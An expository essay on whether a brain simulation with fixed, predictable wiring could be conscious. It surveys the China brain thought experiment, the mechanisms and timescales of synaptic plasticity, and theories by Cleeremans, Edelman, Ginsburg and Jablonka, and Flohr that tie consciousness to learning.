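# Changing connections and consciousness: would a brain simulation with fixed, predictable wiring lack something that experience needs?

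## The objection: what a fixed simulation of a brain leaves out

A brain simulation is a computer model that calculates, step by step, what the cells of a brain do. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether an accurate enough simulation of a human brain would be conscious or only behave as if it were. One reason for doubt is that people tend to picture the simulation as sending signals along routes its builders fixed in advance, while a living brain keeps changing the connections between its cells. Anyone who thinks experience depends on these changes will conclude that the simulation has no experience, however well it behaves.

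Neurons are cells that receive signals from one another and fire, or send out a brief electrical pulse, when those signals are strong enough. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another. Plasticity is any change, lasting or temporary, that activity causes in how strongly neurons connect or whether they connect at all. Structural plasticity is the growth or loss of synapses, rather than changes in the strength of existing ones. IBE-UNESCO's *Neuroplasticity*, a page from UNESCO's education bureau, explains that brains rely on plasticity for memory, which they store as physical changes. In a computer model of a neural network, a number called the weight represents the strength of each connection.

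### The China brain

The clearest pictures of a mind with fixed routes come from thought experiments in which people act as a machine's parts. The earliest is *The Game*, a short story by the Soviet physicist Anatoly Dneprov (1961). In it, a professor gathers 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium, where each takes binary numbers from a neighbour, does a small calculation and passes on the result according to set rules. The next day they learn that they acted as the switches and memory cells of a Soviet computer and translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows. One character objects that nobody expects a single neuron to think, since many neurons produce a thought together. The professor rejects this and concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking, which he calls "a higher form of motion of living matter". Unlike a brain, which learns by changing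 its routes, Dneprov's machine needs them to stay fixed. When one student leaves early and her neighbour has to pass his numbers to somebody else, the last word of the translation comes out as gibberish.

Philosophers used the idea to test functionalism, the view that a system's causal organisation determines which mental states it has, whatever it is made of. For a functionalist, pain is roughly whichever state results from injury and leads to worry and a cry of "ouch". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Lawrence Davis presented a case against this view at MIT in 1974. He imagined a giant robot with telephone lines and staffed offices instead of nerves. If functionalism is true, the robot is in real pain whenever the clerks carry out the right procedures, whatever they themselves feel.

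The version most philosophers know comes from Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Suppose the government of China agrees to realise a human mind for an hour. It gives each of a billion citizens a two-way radio that links them to one another and to an artificial body, and satellites display a letter that everyone can see. Most retellings have each citizen play one neuron, but in Block's original each citizen carries out one rule from a list called a machine table. Each rule gives the output and next state for a particular current state and input. A state is everything about a system at one moment that helps determine what it does next. Block's example is a machine that sells Coke for a dime. A nickel produces no output but moves the machine into a new state, in which another nickel produces a Coke. The letter on the satellites shows the current state of the system the citizens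 form, and they change it as their rules direct.

The neuron-by-neuron version makes the fixed routes easier to see. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, every citizen has a list of phone numbers and calls everyone on it when their own phone rings. Nobody needs to say anything, because only the pattern of calls matters. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson give more exact instructions in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*. The phones show who is calling, and particular combinations of callers require a citizen to dial particular others, so each citizen does what their assigned neuron would do.

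Block meant his case as an objection to functionalism. Together, the citizens have the same functional organisation as a person, so a functionalist has to accept that the whole arrangement has a person's experiences, including pain. Yet it is hard to believe that there is anything it is like to be that arrangement. The phrase "what it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. In the sense at issue here, a system is conscious if its states feel some way to it, whether or not it is intelligent or can talk about them. Philosophers call these felt qualities qualia, and Block called his argument the Absent Qualia Argument.

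Block did not treat the intuition as proof. He admitted that no physical mechanism seems likely to have qualia, "least of all a brain". But people know from their own case that brains have qualia, and they have no such knowledge about a radio network designed to mimic a person. Block therefore relied on a more general principle, that one should not accept a doctrine with an absurd consequence if there is no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way to explain away the absurdity, and no good reason to believe the doctrine. He added that a good explanation of why the consequence only seems absurd would defeat his argument.

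Daniel Dennett, by contrast, concluded that the China brain would have a mind. He distrusted intuitions about such cases because the people who form them rarely imagine the complexity involved. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson attribute these intuitions to the China brain's size instead. Microbe-sized philosophers travelling through a human brain would see widely spaced objects exchanging simple signals, and might deny just as confidently that any intelligence was present. This is a decent explanation of why the China brain seems mindless, but Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson offer it as a defence of functionalism about beliefs and desires. They treat feeling as a separate and difficult matter, so the explanation doesn't answer Block's doubt about qualia.

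### The objection in premises

None of these arguments turns on whether the wiring changes. Block came nearest when he suggested that people doubt the China brain partly because they assume, not unreasonably, that mental states depend on having a human psychology or neurophysiology. The objection from plasticity picks out one piece of neurophysiology and makes it essential:

1. In a simulated brain, signals follow fixed routes.
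2. Real neurons keep changing their connections and form new ones, in ways that nobody can foretell.
3. Consciousness needs connections that change in this way.
4. Therefore a simulated brain is not conscious.

The claim that signals follow fixed routes is true of the citizens with their telephone lists but not of every possible simulation, because a programmer can also write rules that change the connections. Functionalists emphasize this point.

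It is well established that connections between real neurons change, but more doubtful that they change unpredictably. IBE-UNESCO's *The plastic brain* gives reading, writing and mathematics as examples of skills that alter connections or produce new ones. However, genes establish the brain's basic structure before birth, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why is brain plasticity important?* (2016), and the mature brain forms new neurons in very few places. Much of the layout is therefore predictable in outline. The fact that the rest changes does not settle whether anyone could predict it in detail.

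The remaining claim is that consciousness needs such change, and the argument as it stands gives no reason to believe it. Some of the claim's appeal comes from the word "fixed", which covers three claims about a simulation: that its connections do not change, that its behaviour is predictable, and that it cannot learn. Each of these can be true without the others.

Being predictable and having fixed wiring are separate properties. Random noise in the firing of simulated neurons would make a simulation unpredictable even if its weights never changed. A simulation can also change its weights constantly by an exact rule, and anyone who knows the rule, the starting weights and the inputs can work out what every weight will be.

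Learning can also be separated from changing connections, though less clearly. The Coke machine responds to a second nickel differently from the first, though its table doesn't change. Nobody would call that learning, but a bigger table can hold much more of the past. People learn things in an hour, so a table that matches a person for an hour must include the states that the person would enter by learning. Block's citizens could move through those states without changing a rule. Similarly, a recurrent network has loops, so its past activity affects its present activity even if no weight changes. A feedforward network with fixed weights keeps no trace of earlier inputs, because it has no loops and signals pass through it only once, from input to output.

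A system can follow fixed rules while its contents change. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson discuss a version of John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a book of instructions. In their version, the book also contains instructions for modifying it, so the answers come to depend on what people have asked before, even though the man still only follows the book.

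### Five systems to compare

Five imaginary systems make it easier to keep these claims apart.

A replay plays back a recording of all the activity in a brain. Its neurons fire in the right order, but none of them fires because another did, so a different input would not change what they do. In a simulation, neurons do cause one another to fire, so a different input could change the activity. Block argued that a system's organisation at a given time depends partly on what it would have done with a different input or in a different state. The citizens in his thought experiment can therefore share a person's organisation even though they run for only an hour.

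A lookup table pairs every possible input with a stored output. If each entry covers a whole history of inputs, the table's replies can match those of someone who remembers the start of the conversation. Philosophers call such a machine Blockhead, after Ned Block.

A fixed-connection simulation calculates each neuron's firing from the firing of the others, using weights and wiring that stay the same. A plastic simulation also calculates how activity changes the weights and adds or removes connections. In a plastic simulation with random events, chance affects some of the firing or some of these changes.

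| System | Do its connections stay the same? | Could somebody predict it? | Is it unable to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Yes, though no connection does any work | Yes, from the recording | Yes |
| Lookup table | Yes, in that the list never changes | Yes, from the list and the inputs | Yes, though its outputs can match a learner's |
| Fixed-connection simulation | Yes | Yes, from the weights, state and inputs | It cannot store anything in its weights, but loops can carry some of the past |
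| Plastic simulation | No | Yes, from the same facts and the rule for change | No |
| Plastic simulation with random events | No | Not in detail | No |

In the question "Could somebody predict it?", "somebody" means an observer who knows everything about the system and can calculate without limit. Real observers could often find out what the simulation will do only by running it. To be unpredictable even to the ideal observer, the simulation must get its random events from a physical source of chance. Computers usually produce "random" numbers from a formula, and anyone who had the formula and its starting value could predict them.

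The replay best fits the objection's description, and hardly anyone would defend it as conscious. The simulations further down the table make more useful comparisons. A fixed-connection simulation and a plastic one can both be fully predictable, so unpredictability could not explain a difference in consciousness between them. The two plastic simulations both change their connections and learn, and differ only in whether chance is involved. If the objection is about plasticity, an objector should care whether the connections change, but not whether chance is involved.

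### What "needs plasticity" could mean

The claim that consciousness needs changing connections is ambiguous in another way. It could mean that the connections must have changed in the past, that they must be able to change, or that they must be changing during the experience.

On one version of the objection, a system is conscious only if past learning has shaped its connections. A fixed-connection simulation copied from an adult brain is then a borderline case, because learning did shape its pattern of weights, but in the original person's brain. Block considers a newly made, cell-for-cell duplicate of a person who remembers having a bar mitzvah. The duplicate cannot remember having one, because it never did. Remembering depends on history in this way, but it is much harder to believe that pain does. If a copied history does not count, the duplicate would feel nothing when it first stubbed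 its toe, even though its living brain is exactly like the original's.

The claim could instead be that a conscious system must be able to learn now, whether or not it is learning anything. If learning means changing connections, every fixed-connection simulation fails this test, while one whose connections can change passes even when no weight is changing. Two simulations could then go through identical activity for a second, and only the one with a rule for changing its weights could be conscious, even if that rule never came into play. Functionalists often say that what a system would have done matters, but someone who thinks experience depends only on what actually happens in a system will find this result hard to accept.

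The most demanding version of the objection is that connections must be changing during an experience. It is also the easiest to refute, since one clear case of experience without the relevant change would be enough. Much depends on which changes count and how fast they are, because an experience can last less than a second and some changes at synapses take far longer. Somebody who requires only past learning might accept that a fixed copy of an adult brain is conscious. If change during the experience is required, the copy is not conscious, and neither is a living brain at any moment when its connections hold still.

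## How connections in living brains change

Some connections in a living brain are probably always changing. They change by several mechanisms, which work at very different speeds. The fastest adjust an existing synapse within milliseconds, and their effects soon fade, while a new neuron takes weeks to begin receiving signals. Someone who thinks consciousness needs changing connections could mean any of these kinds of change.

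### Changes that fade within seconds

At most synapses, the sending neuron releases a chemical called a transmitter, and receptors on the receiving neuron detect it. Short-term plasticity alters how much transmitter each pulse releases, and it has two opposing forms. In depression, a pulse uses up some of the transmitter that is ready for release, so less is available for the next pulse. In facilitation, a pulse leaves calcium in the sending neuron, which makes the next pulse release a larger share of the remaining transmitter.

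Two equations can describe both processes. In the version in *Exact neural mass model for synaptic-based working memory*, x is the fraction of transmitter available and u is the share of it that a pulse releases:

dx/dt = (1 − x)/τd − u·x·A

du/dt = (U₀ − u)/τf + U₀·(1 − u)·A

Here A is the activity of the sending neurons. When they are silent, x recovers towards 1 and u falls back to its resting value, U₀, at speeds that depend on τd and τf. A synapse with a low U₀ tends to facilitate. Suppose two pulses arrive too close together for any recovery, and each raises u before releasing transmitter. If U₀ is 0.05, the first pulse releases about 10% of the full supply and the second about 13%. If U₀ is 0.5, the first releases 75% and the second 22%.

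According to *Short-term plasticity influences episodic memory recall*, these effects last from milliseconds to seconds. Augmentation, a slower process related to facilitation, may last long enough to help people remember when things happened. *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory* describes a model by Mongillo and Tsodyks in which augmentation builds up and decays over several seconds, and so records the order and timing of remembered items. The model is conceptual and is not based on particular recordings, but it makes the testable prediction that disrupting augmentation should impair memory for order and timing without impairing memory for the items themselves.

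### Long-term potentiation

Long-term potentiation, or LTP, is a lasting increase in a synapse's strength after a burst of activity. *Synaptic memory and CaMKII* (Nicoll and Schulman, 2023) describes a typical experiment on a slice of hippocampus, a part of the brain that many kinds of memory depend on. Researchers stimulate the incoming fibres once every ten seconds for 25 minutes and measure the response. They then give 100 stimuli in one second. For the rest of the experiment they return to the slow rate, and each stimulus produces a clearly larger response than before the burst.

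Two types of receptor make this possible, both of which bind glutamate, the transmitter at most excitatory synapses. AMPA receptors carry most of the ordinary signal. NMDA receptors contribute little while the receiving neuron is at rest, because a magnesium ion blocks their channel. If the neuron becomes strongly excited, the change in voltage drives the magnesium out and calcium flows in through the channel.

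The calcium activates an enzyme called CaMKII. Parts of the enzyme then chemically modify one another, which keeps it active after the calcium has gone. The enzyme attaches to the NMDA receptor, and more AMPA receptors gather at the synapse. From then on, the same amount of glutamate has a larger effect.

The NMDA channel therefore lets calcium in only when the sending neuron has released glutamate and the receiving neuron is already excited. The psychologist Donald Hebb had predicted a rule of this kind, and neuroscientists call plasticity Hebbian when it depends on activity in both neurons. The rule explains why stimulating only one or a few fibres fails to produce LTP, and why inactive synapses nearby do not strengthen. A modest rise in calcium weakens the synapse instead, because it favours enzymes that cause AMPA receptors to leave, as Capó, Rebassa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Future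 Perspectives of NMDAR in CNS Disorders*.

Neuroscientists agree about what triggers LTP, and most now accept that extra AMPA receptors account for the stronger response. They are less sure what keeps the synapse strong. Nicoll and Schulman argue that CaMKII does this while bound to the NMDA receptor, but they acknowledge that many earlier attempts to show this failed. Most of the research covers only the first hour of LTP.

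Nicoll and Schulman distinguish between how the brain stores long-term memories and working memories. Long-term memories survive brain cooling and barbiturate overdoses that temporarily silence neurons, so something other than continuing activity must store them. For working memory, which holds information for tens of seconds at most, they think the evidence favours storage in ongoing activity. If they are right, keeping something in mind for a moment does not require a new change at the synapses, which somewhat weakens the objection that experience needs changing connections.

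### Learning a place in one run

A change triggered in seconds can still matter for learning. Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field. Milstein, Li and colleagues studied how these fields move in *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* (2021). They recorded from single neurons while mice ran around a circular treadmill about 185 centimetres long. On a few laps, they injected current into the neuron for 300 milliseconds at a chosen position. This produced a plateau potential, a long electrical event in the branches where the neuron receives its inputs.

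In most cases the cell's place field shifted towards that position. Afterwards its peak was on average 19.5 centimetres from that position. Inputs active near the time of the plateau had strengthened, and in many cells those active two to six seconds away from it had weakened. Milstein and colleagues concluded that the direction of change depends on a synapse's existing strength, so weak inputs tend to strengthen and strong ones tend to weaken.

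This is called behavioural timescale plasticity because it can link events seconds apart, whereas standard Hebbian rules require activity in the two neurons to coincide within milliseconds. Earlier work by the same researchers showed that a plateau potential could give a silent cell a place field in a single trial. Something similar seems to happen without injected current. *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations* reports that silent neurons in learning mice gained place fields in one lap, after an average of about 23 laps without one.

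This is probably the objector's best evidence that important connections can change during ordinary events. However, it changes the strength of existing synapses and does not require new ones. It may also be limited to CA1, the region of the hippocampus where researchers found it. In 2026, *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* still listed as an open question whether this plasticity works elsewhere.

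### Synapses that come and go

Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on dendritic spines, tiny outgrowths from a neuron's receiving branches. Researchers can photograph the same spines in a live animal for weeks. In *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015) photographed spines in mice every three days for 21 days and saw the same 46% of them in every session.

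The raw figure was misleading because spines in CA1 are packed closely enough to blur together. When the team checked some of the same branches with a sharper microscope, 23% of the apparent single spines turned out to be two spines and 6% to be three. A blurred pair seems to survive until both spines have gone. After correcting for this, Attardo and colleagues found that the best-fitting model had no permanent spines. The average spine lasted about ten days, so nearly the whole pattern of connections would disappear in three to six weeks. But when they analyzed earlier data from the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, they found that about 60% of spines there were stable over very long periods.

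Later work leaves the hippocampal figure uncertain. Rais and Wiegert (2026), in *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, note that estimates range from highly stable spines to almost complete turnover, and that many studies repeatedly anaesthetised the animals, which affects spines. They followed 929 spines in awake mice for 16 days. Of these, 19.7% were present throughout, and 45.6% appeared and then vanished.

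They also stimulated neurons that send signals to these spines. Most of the spines that responded did so in just one session, yet each branch's overall response stayed about the same. A neuron's individual connections can evidently change a great deal while its total input from a group of cells hardly changes.

Learning influences which spines survive. In *Linking functional and structural dendritic spine remodeling during fear learning and extinction*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that in mice that learned to fear a stimulus, activity during learning protected spines and made their neighbours more likely to disappear over the following days. Spines also come and go when an animal isn't learning anything in particular. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* discusses studies of mice learning a movement, where this background turnover was fast enough to eventually remove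 the newly formed connections.

An animal that is not learning still has an active brain, so these studies do not show that spines change without activity. Gianluigi Mongillo, Simon Rumpel and Yonatan Loewenstein argued in a 2017 review that they do. *Randomly fluctuating neural connections may implement a consolidation mechanism* also describes large, rapid changes in spine volume that appear random and can occur without learning. In the model in *Homeostatic Plasticity Achieved by Incorporation of Random Fluctuations and Soft-Bounded Hebbian Plasticity*, such fluctuations keep reshuffling synapses after the neurons fall silent, but this result follows from the model's assumptions, not from measurement.

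Strictly speaking, changes that activity does not cause are not plasticity. Some of these changes are expected in any living tissue, since most synaptic proteins have half-lives of only two to five days, according to *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*. They may even hinder the brain. *Stable memory with unstable synapses* presents a model in which memories survive fluctuating connections, which suggests that a brain could work despite some of this change. Anyone who argues that experience needs every change in the wiring would have to include these changes too.

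### New neurons and the limits of rewiring

Scientists still dispute whether adult humans grow new neurons. In 2018, Shawn Sorrells and colleagues looked for young neurons in the hippocampus and found none in adults. The same year, Maura Boldrini and colleagues reported thousands of them, even in people in their seventies. Both teams stained tissue for proteins typical of young neurons, but scientists disagree about how well those proteins survive after death and whether other cells also make them. In 2025, Ionut Dumitru and colleagues used gene activity in individual cells to identify dividing precursor cells in the hippocampi of some adults. Some adults therefore probably form new neurons, but it is still unclear how many they form and how important those neurons are.

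In any case, new neurons develop too slowly to contribute to the experience during which they form. In adult rodents, where their existence is much less controversial, new cells in the hippocampus grow their first spines only after about 16 days, according to *Early spinogenesis in postnatally-born hippocampal granule cells*.

Popular accounts of plasticity often rely on dramatic recoveries from injury. *Consciousness, brain, neuroplasticity* (Askenasy and Lehmann, 2013) describes a man known as I.K., who lost almost a quarter of his brain to a stroke at 66. Four years later he was writing books, painting and playing the piano with his left hand. Askenasy and Lehmann suggest that his conscious decision to live as well as he could helped reorganise his brain. They also mention that years of music and painting may have left him with an unusually well-developed right hemisphere, which the stroke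 spared. Only the first explanation involves much rewiring, and a single case can't show which is right.

In 2023, the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer went much further in *Against Cortical Reorganisation*. They re-examined classic studies of amputation, blindness, deafness and stroke, and concluded that brain regions do not take over functions they previously had no capacity to perform. Such takeovers can seem to happen partly because of how researchers map the brain. They often assign each area to the input that drives it most strongly, so weaker inputs don't appear on the map. If an injury removes the strongest input, a weaker one that was there all along can look new.

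Makin and Krakauer accept that people learn and that synapses change. They think Hebbian and other forms of plasticity strengthen existing pathways, within limits that the brain's structure sets throughout life. The objection to fixed wiring can still hold if it concerns the strength of connections, but it loses much of its support if it depends on the brain freely building new routes.

### When activity and connections change together

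In many models of neural networks, training sets the weights and then only activity changes. Clark and Abbott (2024), in *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics*, studied a recurrent network in which both keep changing. With the terms slightly rearranged, their equations are:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ (Jᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼ)·φ(xⱼ)

p·dAᵢⱼ/dt = −Aᵢⱼ + (k/N)·φ(xᵢ)·φ(xⱼ)

The first equation gives the activity of neuron i. Its internal level, xᵢ, decays on its own and rises or falls with signals from the other neurons. The function φ converts each neuron's level into an output between −1 and 1. The weight of each connection has a fixed random part, J, and a changing part, A. If k is positive, the second equation makes A grow when the two neurons' outputs have the same sign. A fades when the outputs stop, and p sets how slowly it fades. N is the number of neurons.

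Neurons and synapses therefore drive each other. When Hebbian plasticity is strong, the slow changes in the synapses dominate, and Clark and Abbott suggest thinking of the network as synapses connected by neurons, the reverse of the usual picture.

Clark and Abbott also tested what happens if the changing part of the weights suddenly freezes. With weak plasticity, the network's irregular activity continues and retains no trace of the moment of freezing. With strong plasticity, the activity settles into a steady pattern close to the one it had at that moment, and stays there until the weights can change again. They propose this as a way for a brain to hold something in working memory.

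If real brains had strong plasticity of this kind, a simulation with fixed connections would produce different activity, and a critic could point to that difference without first settling anything about consciousness. But the effect requires fast Hebbian plasticity, and the conventional view is that fast plasticity depends only on the sending neuron. Clark and Abbott cite experiments that support a fast Hebbian kind, and add that researchers could easily overlook it because the change at any one synapse is so small. In their model, if a neuron has 10,000 inputs, the changing part of each synapse's strength would be only about a hundredth as large as the fixed part.

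Aitken and Mihalas (2023), in *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations*, removed the loops altogether, to see what changing synapses can do by themselves. In their network every trained weight W has a multiplier M, so the working weight is W·(1 + M). After each input the multiplier changes by a simple rule:

new M = λ·(old M) + η·(receiving activity)·(sending activity)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, makes old changes fade, and η sets the size of new ones. Training fixes λ, η and W. M starts at zero for each new sequence of inputs.

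One task was to decide which of two categories a sequence contained more evidence for. A feedforward network with fixed weights could not do this, because it retained nothing from earlier items. The network with changing multipliers learned to do it almost perfectly. The latest input explained 87% of the variation in its neurons' activity, while the accumulated evidence explained 21%. In a simple recurrent network with fixed weights, the figures were 19% and 53%. The recurrent network kept its running total in its activity, while the network with changing multipliers kept it in M, which Aitken and Mihalas therefore call the network's state.

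The model shows that changing synapses can hold recent information, but not which biological process does so. The rule doesn't specify how long a step lasts, so the same equations could describe changes over a fraction of a second or over hours.

### Which changes are fast enough?

The biological processes that change connections in living brains differ in speed by a factor of a million or more. A brief perception, such as recognising a face, takes less than a second.

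| Kind of change | How fast it happens | How long it lasts | Could it happen within a brief perception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term facilitation and depression | With each pulse | Milliseconds to seconds, longer in some forms | Yes |
| Behavioural timescale plasticity | Links activity several seconds apart and can take effect after one trial | Long enough to keep a place field on later laps | Probably not, though it could within a longer experience |
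| Long-term potentiation | A second of strong stimulation can trigger it | An hour or more | The trigger could, but most of the effect comes later |
| A new synapse | About an hour or more | Days to months | No |
| A new neuron | About 16 days to its first spines in adult rodents | Potentially years | No |

Synapses can form in as little as an hour in cultured neurons, according to *Rapid and continuous activity-dependent plasticity of olfactory sensory input*. *Three-Dimensional Structure of Dendritic Spines Revealed by Volume Electron Microscopy Techniques* describes spines that had the typical structure of a synapse about an hour and a half after they appeared. New spines can respond to glutamate sooner than that, but a spine does not guarantee a working synapse. *Opposing Effects of Neuronal Activity on Structural Plasticity* reports that new spines take a few hours to match mature ones.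 A person could have thousands of brief perceptions in the time one synapse takes to form.

A brain has so many synapses that some are always being completed. If spines last ten days on average, a neuron with 10,000 of them loses and replaces one about every minute and a half, and a hundred thousand such neurons would lose more than a thousand every second. The wiring of the whole brain therefore changes during almost any perception. The objector could point to this turnover in reply, but most of these changes began long before the perception and have nothing to do with it, and many occur on neurons that play no part in it. The objector would need a reason to think that seeing a face depends on a spine that happens to mature somewhere else at the same time.

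Short-term plasticity avoids this problem because it is fast enough and happens at the synapses that carry the signals for the face. But it fits the original objection poorly, since that objection stressed that real neurons form new connections in ways nobody can predict. Facilitation and depression only adjust existing connections, they fade within seconds or minutes, and two short equations describe them fairly well. Anyone who defends the objection by appealing to them has to explain why a temporary change in the amount of transmitter would determine whether there is any experience.

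## Theories that tie consciousness to plasticity

The objection to fixed simulations assumes that experience depends on changing connections, and several theories of consciousness give reasons to think so. They differ on when the connections must change. In some theories, a brain must already have learned certain things. In others, the ability to learn is a sign of consciousness, or synapses must change while an experience is forming.

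### Learning to be conscious

The Belgian psychologist Axel Cleeremans makes the most direct case with his "radical plasticity thesis", which holds that a brain learns to be conscious. Cleeremans (2011) begins with a thermostat, which responds to temperature without knowing that it does or caring whether the room is hot or cold. A builder could add a voice that announced its decisions, but that would only be another mechanism attached from outside. He thinks a conscious system has to find out about its own states and come to prefer some to others, and that it can do this only by learning.

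Cleeremans uses an early neural network to show what is missing. In 1986 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on the family trees of an English and an Italian family. Given "Maria" and "wife", for example, it had to produce "Roberto". Some of the network's internal units came to respond to people's nationality, even though the input didn't include it. The network could use this information only to produce its next answer, and no other part of it registered that the information was there. Cleeremans borrows a distinction from Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith to say that the knowledge was in the system but was not knowledge for the system.

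That requires one pattern of activity to represent another. Cleeremans calls this a metarepresentation and suggests that brains acquire them by constantly trying to predict their own activity. For instance, activity in the supplementary motor area regularly comes before activity in the primary motor cortex, which sends commands to move. The connection between the two areas already reflects this regularity, but the rest of the brain cannot use it until some neurons learn to represent it. Cleeremans proposes that once they do, the person experiences the early activity as an intention to move.

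Only some patterns of activity are good candidates for this treatment, depending on their stability (how long they last), strength (how many neurons take part and how active they are) and distinctiveness (how little they overlap with the patterns for similar things). A word that flashes up too briefly to see produces a weak pattern, which can speed up a later response but is too weak for other parts of the brain to represent. As practice makes patterns stronger, people become aware of what they are doing. After a great deal of practice, the pattern is so reliable that awareness becomes optional, so learning can also remove things from experience. *Learning to be conscious* (Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of adults who count the letter F in a passage and miss the ones in "of", because skilled readers barely notice such words.

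A strong, stable and distinctive pattern can still be unconscious. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the visual cortex, respond correctly to objects they say they cannot see. Cleeremans concludes that consciousness also requires a metarepresentation.

He and his colleagues built simple networks to show how a system could acquire one. In the example he describes most fully, one network learned to name the digits 0 to 9 from patterns of seven segments, like those on a digital watch. The activity of its 100 internal units fed into a second network, which had 100 internal units of its own and two outputs, a high bet and a low bet. The second network learned to bet high when the first network's answer was right and low when that answer was wrong.

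The researchers trained both networks together for 200 rounds and averaged the results of ten runs. The first network improved steadily from chance (10%) to a perfect score. The second did well at the start because the first was nearly always wrong, so a low bet was nearly always correct. Its accuracy then fell to chance (50%) at about round 40, and rose again as it learned which patterns of internal activity went with right answers. Cleeremans compares the low point to unconscious knowledge, because the system was naming digits far better than chance while its bets were no better than guesses. When the researchers made the second network learn much more slowly, its accuracy followed a similar course with a smaller dip.

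The bets depend on earlier changes in the weights but not on further ones. If somebody froze both networks after the last round, the second would go on betting just as well on the same ten digits. Cleeremans does not think these networks are conscious. In 2011 he argued that the artificial systems of the time were not conscious because they had not learned about their representations by themselves, over their own development, and did not care what happened to them.

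His formal statements of the thesis also refer to past learning. Cleeremans (2008), in *Consciousness*, wrote that experience occurs if and only if a system "has learned about its own representations of the world". In 2011 he added that those representations must have acquired value for the system. He also assumes that only patterns of activity can be directly conscious, and that the knowledge stored in connections affects experience by shaping those patterns. Over short periods, feedback between brain regions can make a pattern strong and stable without new learning. On these assumptions, stopping all plasticity for a second would remove nothing from the experience unless it altered the activity.

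Other passages suggest something stronger. Cleeremans and colleagues describe consciousness as the product of "active, plasticity-driven mechanisms", and a description of one of his projects in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, calls learning and plasticity "constitutive of consciousness". He also treats learning as mandatory, in that the connections between two groups of neurons change whenever both are active together, whether or not anyone intends to learn. If this is true of brains, learning accompanies every human experience, but experience could still depend only on what the brain learned earlier. The thesis most clearly supports the claim that consciousness requires past learning.

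Critics of Cleeremans's theory usually object that a representation of a representation need not feel like anything. According to *Cleeremans's Learned Consciousness via Radical Plasticity*, a page on the science and philosophy website Closer To Truth, they also ask whether "caring" about a state already assumes the feeling that the theory is meant to explain. These are serious doubts about whether learning is enough for consciousness, but they leave open whether it is necessary, and the objection to fixed simulations requires only that it is necessary.

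### Selection, and learning as a sign

Gerald Edelman, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on antibodies, thought that brains develop somewhat as immune systems do. The body makes a huge variety of antibodies before it meets an infection, and those that happen to fit it then multiply. In *Neural Darwinism* (1987), Edelman argued that a developing brain likewise produces many groups of neurons with varied connections. Experience then strengthens the synapses of groups whose activity proves useful. Brain systems that signal value, such as those that respond to food or pain, influence which synapses strengthen.

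Edelman used this to explain consciousness in *The Remembered Present* (1989). Selection leaves the brain with a memory of categories that have mattered to the animal. Signals pass continually back and forth between the regions that hold this memory and those categorising the animal's current perceptions. He called this signalling reentry, and he thought it produced a unified scene in which the animal's past gives meaning to what it perceives. No two brains undergo the same selection, so no two have the same wiring. He therefore rejected the comparison between a brain and a computer running a program written in advance.

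The theory makes plasticity essential to building a conscious brain, but the experience itself depends mainly on reentry. In later work with Giulio Tononi, Edelman identified consciousness with a "dynamic core", a large set of neuronal groups that interact strongly with one another for a few tenths of a second. Groups join and leave the core from moment to moment as their activity changes, which can happen without any change in the synapses. Edelman's theory therefore comes closest to requiring past learning and continuing activity in loops. His research group also simulated selection on ordinary computers, which controlled robots whose artificial synapses changed with experience. He thought that people might one day build a conscious artefact.

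Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka connect learning to consciousness more cautiously. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), they propose unlimited associative learning as a marker, an observable sign that an animal's lineage has evolved at least minimal consciousness. An animal with this ability can learn that a new combination of features predicts something good or bad, even though none of the features does so alone. It can also connect events separated in time, build new associations on earlier ones, and change its behaviour when the value of an outcome changes.

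A fish might learn, for instance, that a striped shape with a certain smell means food, while either feature alone means nothing. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that this open-ended learning requires a set of capacities that many researchers already associate with consciousness. The animal has to bind features into a single object, attend to some things and ignore others, hold information over time, evaluate it, and distinguish its own movements from changes in the world. An animal that learns this way probably has all of these capacities.

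On this reasoning, learning is evidence of consciousness, but it does not follow that consciousness consists in learning or stops when learning does. Ginsburg and Jablonka do not infer that an individual feels nothing because an injury has removed its ability to form new associations. The marker supports the claim that a system able to learn in this way is probably conscious. An objection to a fixed simulation would need the converse, that a conscious system must be able to learn, which the marker does not support.

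### Synapses that change as an experience forms

Hans Flohr, a neurobiologist at the University of Bremen, gave plasticity a much more immediate role. In *An information-processing theory of anesthesia* (1995), he proposed that consciousness depends on brief representations that refer to the system itself. He held that the occurrence of such a representation is itself a conscious experience, rather than a cause of one. In his account, the brain produces these representations by forming cell assemblies, groups of neurons whose connections make them fire together, and a person loses consciousness if and only if this activity falls below a critical threshold.

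NMDA receptors matter to the theory because the calcium they let in triggers long-term potentiation. According to McGill University's explanation of Flohr's view, synapses with these receptors strengthen most readily when an animal detects a regularity. Flohr held that receptor activity determines how quickly the brain forms assemblies, and that when activity is too low, they form too slowly for the brain to represent its own condition.

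Flohr's main evidence was anaesthesia. In *The NMDA receptor and general anaesthetic action*, he stated that any drug has anaesthetic properties if it directly blocks the NMDA receptor, as ketamine does, or blocks the plastic processes that calcium triggers. He attributed the action of other anaesthetics to their indirect effects on the same synapses.

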